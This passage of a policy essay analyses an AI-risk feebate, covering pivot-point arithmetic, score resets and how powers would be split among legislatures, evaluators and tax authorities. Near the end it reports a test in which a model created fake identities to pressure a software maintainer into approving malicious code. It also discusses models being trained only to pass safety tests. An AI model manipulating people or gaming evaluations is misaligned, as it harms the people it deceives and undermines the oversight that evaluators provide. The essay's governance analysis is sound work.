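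Revenue is easier to audit, though Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising revenue. Profit is a poor choice because some leading developers don't make any, as Ramzanali points out. The main weakness of revenue is that a developer could train a dangerous model, keep it for internal use and owe almost nothing on it. Faivre and Cen recommend taxing production directly when the harm arises during production and is hard to reverse, which favours using computing power for the most dangerous models. The example below uses revenue because the arithmetic is easier to follow.

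Size alone would be a bad basis for the levy. According to Trout, the American government charged nuclear operators for disaster cover by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more safely.

### The score, the weights and the rate

Reti and Weil want their index to work like a credit rating and to draw on the methods of evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Trout would instead survey experts, including the developers, on how likely particular disasters are. Respondents would earn more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted, which is meant to make honest answers the most profitable.

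A straight-line feebate needs a score with equal steps, like grams of CO2. The difference between scores of 20 and 21 would have to represent as much extra risk as the difference between 79 and 80. Rankings and letter grades don't have this property, so their average can't serve as a pivot point. Trout's method could provide such a score, because multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do gives an amount of money.

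A score based on spending would be easier to verify. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article, says the pair would start with broad categories of safety spending and refine them later. That may be reasonable for a research credit, but a feebate based on spending would reward expensive safety programmes whether or not they worked.

The weights follow from what the levy charges. If payments are in proportion to revenue, then

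neutral pivot point = sum of (revenue × score) ÷ total revenue

A levy on computing power would use each developer's computing power in the same formula.

In theory, the rate should equal the harm that one more point of risk does to other people, but Faivre and Cen note that the size of this harm is often unknown. A low rate changes little. Reti and Weil think a large developer might pay about $10 million a year for disaster insurance, which is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales. A high rate could drive developers out of the market, as Tsoy warns strict regulation could.

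### A feebate for four developers

Suppose four developers have total revenue of $100 billion a year, and the rate is 0.1 percent of revenue per point. A higher score means more risk. The neutral pivot point is

0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 = 40

| Developer | Score | Revenue | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | $40 billion | rebate of $800 million |
| B | 40 | $30 billion | nothing |
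| C | 60 | $20 billion | fee of $400 million |
| D | 80 | $10 billion | fee of $400 million |

Each point of difference between the pivot point and the average changes the government's net revenue by $100 million a year. If officials set the pivot point at the simple average of the four scores, which is 50, the government would lose $1 billion a year.

Revenue weights make less sense here than sales weights do for cars. Twice as many cars produce about twice the emissions, but a disaster caused by developer D might be as bad as one caused by developer A, which is four times as large. To reflect this, officials could charge every developer the same $25 million per point. The neutral pivot point would then be 50, and D's fee would rise from $400 million to $750 million, or 7.5 percent of its revenue.

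The whole $800 million goes to A, the largest developer, which could spend it on making its models more powerful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race between developers who divide their money between safety and performance. In some versions of the model, subsidising the less safety-conscious developer reduces the danger more than subsidising its rival. A rebate differs from a simple subsidy because A would lose part of it if its score got worse, but the model is still a reason to doubt that paying the safest developer always makes the industry safer.

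### When a developer leaves or joins

If developer A closes and the other three keep their revenue and scores, the average becomes

(0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 80) ÷ 0.6 = 53.3

| Developer | Score | Pivot point still at 40 | Pivot point reset to 53.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | nothing | rebate of $400 million |
| C | 60 | fee of $400 million | fee of $133 million |
| D | 80 | fee of $400 million | fee of $267 million |

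B receives $400 million without having changed, and C's fee falls by two-thirds. Every remaining developer is better off financially, even though the industry has become more dangerous on average.

If A's customers move to the other developers in proportion to those developers' size, the pivot point is still 53.3. If they all move to D, it rises to 64, and even C earns a rebate.

A risky newcomer has a similar effect. Suppose a fifth developer with a score of 90 takes a tenth of the revenue of each of the other four, giving it a tenth of the market. This raises the neutral pivot point from 40 to 45, so B earns a rebate.

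A single manufacturer's departure seldom moves the average this much in a car market with a dozen large manufacturers. With only a handful of AI developers, officials could limit the problem by moving the pivot point only in response to score changes among developers present in both years. After A's closure, B, C and D have the same scores as before, so the pivot point would stay at 40. The government would collect a surplus of $800 million because no remaining developer would earn a rebate.

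### When every score rises

The car analogy also fails in a more basic way. Cars usually get cleaner as technology improves, so a neutral pivot point gets stricter over time. Progress in AI produces more capable models, which can do more damage if someone misuses them or their developers lose control of them. Unless safeguards improve as quickly, the average score gets worse.

Suppose growing capability raises every score by 10 points.

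| Developer | New score | Pivot point still at 40 | Pivot point reset to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | rebate of $400 million | rebate of $800 million |
| B | 50 | fee of $300 million | nothing |
| C | 70 | fee of $600 million | fee of $400 million |
| D | 90 | fee of $500 million | fee of $400 million |
| Government's net receipts | | +$1,000 million | 0 |

The government collects a surplus of $1 billion if the pivot point stays fixed. With a revenue-neutral reset, every developer pays or receives exactly what it did before, although all four have become more dangerous. The reset has loosened the standard, so a score of 45, which would have led to a fee the year before, now earns a rebate.

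Under a neutral reset, each developer still has an incentive to be careful. If A had kept its score at 20 while the others went up by 10, the neutral pivot point would have been 46 and A's rebate would have been $1,040 million, or $240 million more. Under a fixed pivot point, A would have gained $400 million by keeping its score at 20; the difference is due to A's large market share. But a neutral reset does remove the cost to the industry as a whole when all four developers become riskier together.

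The government can't solve this by keeping the pivot point at 40 and returning the surplus to developers in proportion to revenue. Each would get back 1 percent of its revenue, which is worth 10 points at this rate:

rate × (score − 40) − rate × 10 = rate × (score − 50)

This is the same as resetting the pivot point to 50. To keep the stricter standard, the government has to save the surplus for later deficits or spend it on something that doesn't depend on developers' revenue, such as the independent research that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel favour.

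### Three ways to avoid loosening

Officials could let the pivot point move only towards a stricter level and bank any surplus. They could also announce its path in advance, or set it at the best developer's score. The next table compares these rules with a neutral reset over four years in which every score rises and then falls. Total revenue stays at $100 billion, and officials know each year's average in advance. Brackets show the government's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

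| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40 | 50 | 45 | 32 | |
| Best score | 20 | 30 | 25 | 12 | |
| Neutral reset | 40 (0) | 50 (0) | 45 (0) | 32 (0) | 0 |
| Pivot point that only tightens | 40 (0) | 40 (+1,000) | 40 (+500) | 32 (0) | +1,500 |
| Announced path, 2 points lower each year | 40 (0) | 38 (+1,200) | 36 (+900) | 34 (−200) | +1,900 |
| Best score so far | 20 (+2,000) | 20 (+3,000) | 20 (+2,500) | 12 (+2,000) | +9,500 |

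A pivot point that only tightens keeps the scheme in balance while the industry gets safer, but turns it into a net tax when the industry gets more dangerous. Its weakness is that officials can't loosen it after a mistake. Suppose developer D closes for a year in the original example. The average falls to 35.6, and officials tighten the pivot point to match. When D returns, the average goes back to 40, but the pivot point stays at 35.6. B then pays $133 million a year, although no developer's score has changed. Officials could prevent this by counting only developers present in both years, but an overly optimistic forecast would still leave the pivot point too strict until the industry caught up.

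An announced path doesn't depend on who is in the market, which is a larger advantage with four developers than with a dozen carmakers. In year 4 of the example, the industry beats the path, so rebates exceed fees by $200 million, and the banked surplus easily covers the difference. If the scores had improved from the start, the account would have had no surplus. The path is hard to choose because nobody knows how fast AI risk will rise or fall over the next four years, whereas car regulators had decades of fuel-economy data.

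Setting the pivot point at the best score resembles Japan's Top Runner programme for energy efficiency. Officials test the products on sale in a category and use the best one as the basis for a standard that manufacturers must meet later. The Energy Conservation Center, Japan (ECCJ 2006) explains that the standard for televisions was the lowest annual electricity use on the market plus an allowance for technical progress. According to the IEA's *Top Runner Programme*, each manufacturer must meet the standard on the weighted average of its products in the category, so it can still sell some inefficient ones.

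Top Runner relies mostly on publicity to enforce its targets. The United Nations' *Top Runner Program* says that officials publicise when a manufacturer fails to meet the target or make a good-faith effort. The government can also issue orders and fines, but Future Policy's *Japan’s Top Runner Programme* reports that it had never needed to, because manufacturers had always met or exceeded their targets. However, manufacturers help to set the targets, so some targets may have been easy to meet.

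If a feebate's pivot point were set at the best score, nobody would receive a rebate, and the scheme would become a tax on every developer except the safest. In year 1 of the example, A would pay nothing and the other three would pay $2 billion.

A pivot point set at the best score so far would also give the safest developer only a weak incentive to improve. If A improved its score from 20 to 10, the pivot point would also move to 10, and A would still pay nothing and receive nothing. Its only gain would be that its competitors paid $600 million more. If the pivot point followed the current best score instead, A could let its score worsen to B's 40 without paying anything.

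The safest developer might also be the one with the weakest models, so officials could group AI developers by capability and give each group its own pivot point. ECCJ says Japan similarly had separate standards for cathode-ray, liquid-crystal and plasma televisions. But a developer just above a boundary would have a reason to make its models look less capable, and most groups would contain only one or two developers.

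An announced path seems the best of these rules for a market with so few developers, provided officials set it for a short period and save the early surpluses. Top Runner is more useful as a source of evidence, because if one developer has reached a score of 20 with highly capable models, officials have good reason to believe that others can get there in time.

### How often to reset

Under Top Runner, three to ten years pass between setting a target and judging the results, according to APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. That pace suits refrigerators, but AI developers may replace their products several times in one year.

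Proposals for AI use shorter intervals. Trout suggests a survey at regular intervals, such as once a year, with the fee scale fixed in between. ARI (2026) wants developers to tell the federal government every quarter how far they have automated their own research, because this automation could make progress too fast for any fixed review cycle. Developers would have four business days to report a material change. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a ceiling on risk for each month.

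The cost of waiting is easy to estimate. If the average score moves steadily and officials reset the pivot point to the current average at the start of each interval, then

yearly imbalance = rate × yearly revenue × points moved per year × interval in years ÷ 2

Suppose the average rises by 2 points a month. With a yearly reset, the pivot point is correct in January but 24 points too low by the end of December. The average error is 12 points, which gives the government a surplus of $1.2 billion. With quarterly resets the surplus is $300 million, and with monthly resets it is $100 million. If scores instead improve at the same speed, the government runs deficits of the same size.

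Up-to-date scores matter more than an up-to-date pivot point. A stale pivot point shifts every developer's payment by the same percentage of revenue, but a stale score charges a developer for models it has already replaced. Suppose developer C has a score of 60 for nine months and then releases a safer model that brings it down to 20. An assessment on 31 December would give it a score of 20 for the whole year, while a time-weighted average would give

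60 × 9/12 + 20 × 3/12 = 50

On revenue of $20 billion, the difference is $600 million. If assessments happened only once a year, C could run risky models until December, then replace or restrict them just before the test.

A sensible arrangement would be to score each important model when it comes out, weight the scores by how long and how widely people use each model, and settle payments every quarter. Officials could still announce the pivot points for the next four quarters together, so developers would know them a year ahead even though their scores changed more often.

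### When everyone passes the test

A test can also become too easy for AI models in less than a year. ARC-AGI-3, which measures reasoning ability rather than safety, shows how quickly results can change. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, the foundation had verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

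Suppose a quarter of the safety score measured capability on a test like this, with a higher result counting as more risk. If all four developers improved from 1 to 70 percent, the average score would rise by about 17 points. With a fixed pivot point, the industry's bill would grow by roughly $1.7 billion a year within eight months, while a neutral reset would cancel the whole increase.

A safety test that every developer passes causes the opposite problem. If all four scores fell to 10, a pivot point fixed at 40 would give everyone a rebate, at a cost of $3 billion a year. A revenue-neutral reset to 10 would end all payments. That would be fine if all four developers were equally safe, but they might only have trained their models to pass the test, and officials couldn't tell which from the scores alone. Either way, a developer could gain nothing from further work on safety until officials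 introduced a harder test.

If only part of the score came from that test, the levy would shrink but not fall to zero. Suppose the test had accounted for half of every gap between the four developers' scores, and all four now pass it. The gap between A and D would shrink from 60 points to 30, and at a neutral pivot point each fee and rebate would halve.

Officials would therefore have to replace tests regularly and convert the pivot point each time. France faced a version of this problem when its official emissions test changed. For AI, officials could run the new test on the old models. Suppose the four developers' existing models scored 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the old test and score 35, 50, 65 and 80 on the new one. The old pivot point of 40 becomes 50. The new scores are also closer together, so the rate has to rise by a third, to 0.133 percent of revenue per point, to keep every payment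 the same on the day of the change. If officials left the pivot point at 40 and kept the old rate, the industry would owe an extra $1 billion a year even though no model had become more dangerous.

This simple conversion works only because the new scores keep the developers in the same order and shrink every gap by the same proportion. If the new test reversed the order of B and C, no change to the pivot point or the rate could preserve everyone's payments, and officials would have to decide which test to rely on. Officials would also need access to models developers had already withdrawn, so a law creating the levy would have to require developers to keep them.

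## Who could set the pivot point for AI developers

Running a feebate for AI developers involves four powers: setting the rate and formula, scoring confidential models with chosen safety tests, moving the pivot point, and managing the money, including rebates. Whoever holds these powers needs legal authority, access to information, independence from developers, and speed. No existing institution has all of these, which is a good reason to split the powers among several.

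The money at stake would attract lobbying. In the four-developer example, a one-point change in the pivot point is worth $100 million a year to the industry.

### Fixing the rate and the formula

A compulsory levy on revenue is normally a tax, so a legislature has to create it. Legislatures are slow and have little technical knowledge of AI, but that matters less for the rate, which should seldom change because developers, like carmakers, need to know it while they are still planning a product.

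The formula also involves political choices about which developers should gain or lose money, and an evaluation body has no special competence to make them. The example charged developers in proportion to revenue. If the law instead charged every developer $25 million per point, the scheme would still balance, but B would gain $250 million a year and C $150 million, while D would lose $350 million and A $50 million.

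In the EU, tax measures generally need unanimous agreement among member states, so a single government could block a levy. This limits what the European Commission could do, even though it can already change a technical threshold for AI.

Tax authorities are well placed to collect the levy because they can demand a company's accounts and have experience with disputes like the one over how much of Google's revenue comes from AI. But they have no expertise in judging whether a model is safe.

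### Existing powers to move AI thresholds

The EU and California both have AI laws with thresholds that officials or legislators can update. These thresholds determine which developers or models the rules cover, but no payment depends on them.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission amends this threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary law. Under the full wording on ai-act-law.eu, it does so "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, though the Commission has to judge when a change is necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months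 to object to an amendment and can extend that period by another three.

The Commission can also act on individual models. A scientific panel can alert it to a model that falls below the threshold but seems as capable as those above it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Under Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission rejects such arguments if the developer hasn't substantiated them. A levy would need a similar procedure for contested scores.

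California's SB 53 gives state officials less power. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, under the rule reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Only the legislature can adopt those changes. Earlier drafts let the state's Attorney General rewrite the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but an analysis by the California State Assembly records that this power was removed.

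A predecessor, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, would have gone further by creating an independent Board of Frontier Models and requiring a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, a standard that includes no number. Like Japan's Top Runner targets, this standard should get stricter as the best developers improve. But each developer first decides what the standard requires of it, and the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission, then judges whether the result is good enough. Such a standard can work for a duty to take precautions, but nobody can calculate a fee from it.

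| | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Moved so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10^25 operations | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No |
| SB 53: 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Department of Technology | California legislature | No |
| SB 1047: definition of a covered model | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, with outside approval | Never became law |
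| EU code of practice: "state of the art" | Developers, in their own frameworks | AI Office assesses the result | No number to move |

The Commission's copy of Article 51 still has the original figure. California's register of agency reports, in its entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first recommendations as due on 1 January 2027. Because both laws are young, the unchanged thresholds are weak evidence that officials will neglect them, but they do mean that nobody has yet shown that either procedure works.

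Both procedures would be slow for a levy. A California recommendation delivered on 1 January would normally take effect a year later at the earliest, because ordinary state laws start on the following 1 January. The EU needs three to six months for objections, plus the time to draft the change. In the four-developer example, when the average score moves by 2 points a month, the imbalance is $75 million after a three-month delay, $300 million after six months and $1.2 billion after a year. Doubling the delay quadruples the imbalance because the gap between the pivot point and the average score grows wider as well as lasting longer.

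### Producing the scores

If an error lowers one developer's score, its rivals lose money. Suppose an assessor scores A at 15 instead of 20. The average falls by 2 points, and so does the neutral pivot point. A gains $120 million a year, of which B pays $60 million, C pays $40 million and D pays $20 million. These three would have a strong reason to check A's score, but most of the evidence behind it would be A's trade secrets.

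METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment is a good test of how much an outsider can learn, although the speedup it measured is related to risk and isn't a safety score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

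Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

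These redactions limited what METR could publish, but METR had still seen the evidence. A body that calculates a levy could work the same way, since tax authorities routinely assess companies on confidential records. However, the public and the company's rivals would have to trust a result based on evidence they couldn't see, and hundreds of millions of dollars would depend on it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through the assessment. A levy on computing power would need that figure to exempt safety research. A tax auditor could insist on such a check, whereas a voluntary assessor can only report that the company has withdrawn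 it.

How much access developers give seems to depend on the subject. An earlier METR exercise covered the risk of AI agents operating out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. Developers may be more willing to reveal how they control their models than how they improve them. If so, a score based on safeguards would be easier to publish than one based on capability.

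Even with good access, the estimates are imprecise. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the test results. If a safety score added one point for every 0.1 above 1, the choice of method could change developer A's score by up to 18 points. With a fixed pivot point, that difference would be worth $720 million a year. The legislature would have to make the assessor choose its method before seeing the data.

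Letting developers score themselves would save time, but Anthropic's reports are a reason for caution. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

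Rounding 1.97 to "less than 2" would be less tempting under the straight-line score just described than with a threshold nearby, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 would be worth only $12 million a year to developer A. Weak evidence is the larger problem, and a company can rely on it in good faith. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

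Independent evaluators have conflicts of interest too, though smaller ones. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did accept free use of the company's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. A legal right of access would remove that worry, and public funding would reduce evaluators' dependence on free use of the models.

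Government evaluators are the main alternative. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute began as testing bodies without a regulator's powers and relied on developers' cooperation. Their tests can still produce the kind of evidence needed for a score. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos 5 model, in a test by the UK institute, created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code.

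CAISI would be close to most of the leading developers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The UK institute has less of a conflict of interest but would find it harder to compel an American company to open its systems. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and access to a model for evaluation.

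These bodies also share expertise with the private evaluators. METR says it partners with the UK institute and gives the AI Office technical help. A government would probably end up hiring some of the same people whichever body it chose. A public body should still hold the legal power to demand evidence and sign off a score, because the courts can review it and it can't lose its access by annoying a developer.

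### Could developers agree on the pivot point themselves?

Developers have recently proposed jointly setting a moving limit on how capable models may become. The proposal involves no levy or rebate, but it is the closest current example of the industry trying to set its own limit.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported in November that Jakub Pachocki had proposed a measure called perplexity as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

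perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A loss of 2.08 means a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means a stronger model, so a capability limit would be a minimum perplexity.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, that the limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of proposing no limits at all.

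That criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a developer that couldn't show adequate safeguards. It is fairer to the proposal as it stands. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They do suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

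Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after its first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

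The exchange did make valuable data public. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic then published the equivalent figures within weeks. Developers are clearly useful for providing measurements and criticizing those made by others.

Developers have a conflict of interest in setting the pivot point, because every developer gains when it gets looser. If the four developers in the example moved it from 40 to 45, A would gain $200 million a year, B $150 million, C $100 million and D $50 million. Taxpayers would lose the combined $500 million. A strict revenue-neutrality rule would prevent that, but the developers would bargain over the tests and weights instead, and a newcomer would have no say.

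Competition law is another obstacle. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

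The suit is only an allegation, and it concerns the pace of development. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that labs could adopt individually, which is legally safer than a joint agreement. Developers couldn't set a levy's pivot point individually, because they would have to agree on a common figure that determined how much they paid each other. That looks much more like fixing prices. If a government sets the figure by law, developers don't need to agree on one.

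### An automatic formula or official discretion

The best argument for a formula is that it reduces opportunities for lobbying and delay. France left its thresholds alone in 2009 despite forecasting a loss, and New Zealand's officials put off reviewing theirs until the money had nearly run out. If the law moves the pivot point on a fixed date, officials don't have to make an unpopular decision each time. Developers can also work out their payments in advance.

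But a formula depends on its measure keeping the same meaning, which is hard to ensure in AI. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a November 2026 analysis by Ivanov, found that among models anyone can download that had the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability still rose about 52 percent as fast as the best scores for downloadable models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a fixed perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and a levy tied to perplexity would not capture the progress that remained.

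Computing thresholds have a similar weakness. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that they once suited regulators because bigger training runs needed scarce chips and energy that governments could track, and the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do. When developers find ways to get more from the same computing power, size becomes a worse predictor. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to computing power, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

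Discretion lets officials respond to such changes. They could retire a test once developers had learned to pass it, or ignore a jump in the average caused by a developer's departure. The EU's power to designate a model below the computing threshold is a sensible form of discretion because it can cover a dangerous model that the threshold misses.

Giving an official discretion over the pivot point makes the fee hard to predict. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act writes the uncertainty about systemic risk into law, as a flexible but unclear legal category, instead of resolving it. A developer can live with some vagueness in a duty to manage risk, but can't budget for a fee that depends on an official's view of the state of the art. The official can also fail to move the pivot point when it should change, which is as bad as following a bad formula.

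Each side has the stronger argument on a different question. The pivot point should move automatically, so that nobody has to decide each year whether to change it, but judging whether a test has stopped working needs people, because no formula can detect that. The law could therefore set a path for the pivot point in advance and let a board depart from it within narrow limits, say 1 point a quarter, after publishing its reasons. In the example, the largest change the board could make in one decision would be worth $100 million a year.

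That limit would sometimes be too strict. Suppose scores improved by 24 points in a year while the announced path fell by 2 points and the board tightened it by a further 4. The gap would reach 18 points by December, and the scheme would lose about $900 million over the year. The board should have more freedom to tighten once the debt passes a set level, but no extra freedom to loosen, because every developer would ask for that.

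### The best-supported division of powers

The legislature should fix the rate, the weights and the first few years of the path. It should also require developers to open their systems to the assessor and keep old models for retesting. A public evaluation body should produce the scores, hiring private evaluators for much of the work. It needs the same legal access to AI systems as the EU AI Office, the technical skill of METR or the UK institute, and a budget that doesn't come from developers.

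A board separate from the evaluation body should move the pivot point. If the evaluation body moved it, any complaint about a score would also become a complaint about the pivot point, and officials could cover up a scoring error by adjusting it. The nearest model is SB 1047's board, with fixed terms for its members and a ban on working for developers for some time after they leave. When the evaluation body replaces a test, the board should run both tests on the same models to convert the pivot point to the new test's scale, so that it can't pass off a looser standard as a technical correction.

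The tax authority should collect the fees and pay the rebates, and the treasury should run the balancing account. Neither should have a vote on the board. A finance ministry gains from every point of tightening, so it has the opposite bias to the developers. If the board's forecast might be 5 points out and a correction takes six months, the account needs $250 million of credit:

0.1 percent × $100 billion × 5 points × 0.5 years = $250 million

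Developers should have the right to see the evidence behind their own scores, comment on proposed tests and appeal to a court. They should pay a disputed fee first and claim a refund if they win, because withholding it would leave the fund short until the case ended. Their rivals can't have the same access to that evidence, so the evaluation body would need a second team to rescore a sample without knowing the first results.

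The scores are the weakest point. The legislature, the board and the tax authority could all do their jobs well and still send hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer that was merely good at passing tests. A second team would catch careless mistakes, but it would probably use the same methods and recruit from the same small group of experts, so it could easily miss the same problems as the first. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing these problems because most of the evidence would be secret. A legal right of access can force a developer to hand over its models and records, but it doesn't give anyone the ability to measure how dangerous those models are.
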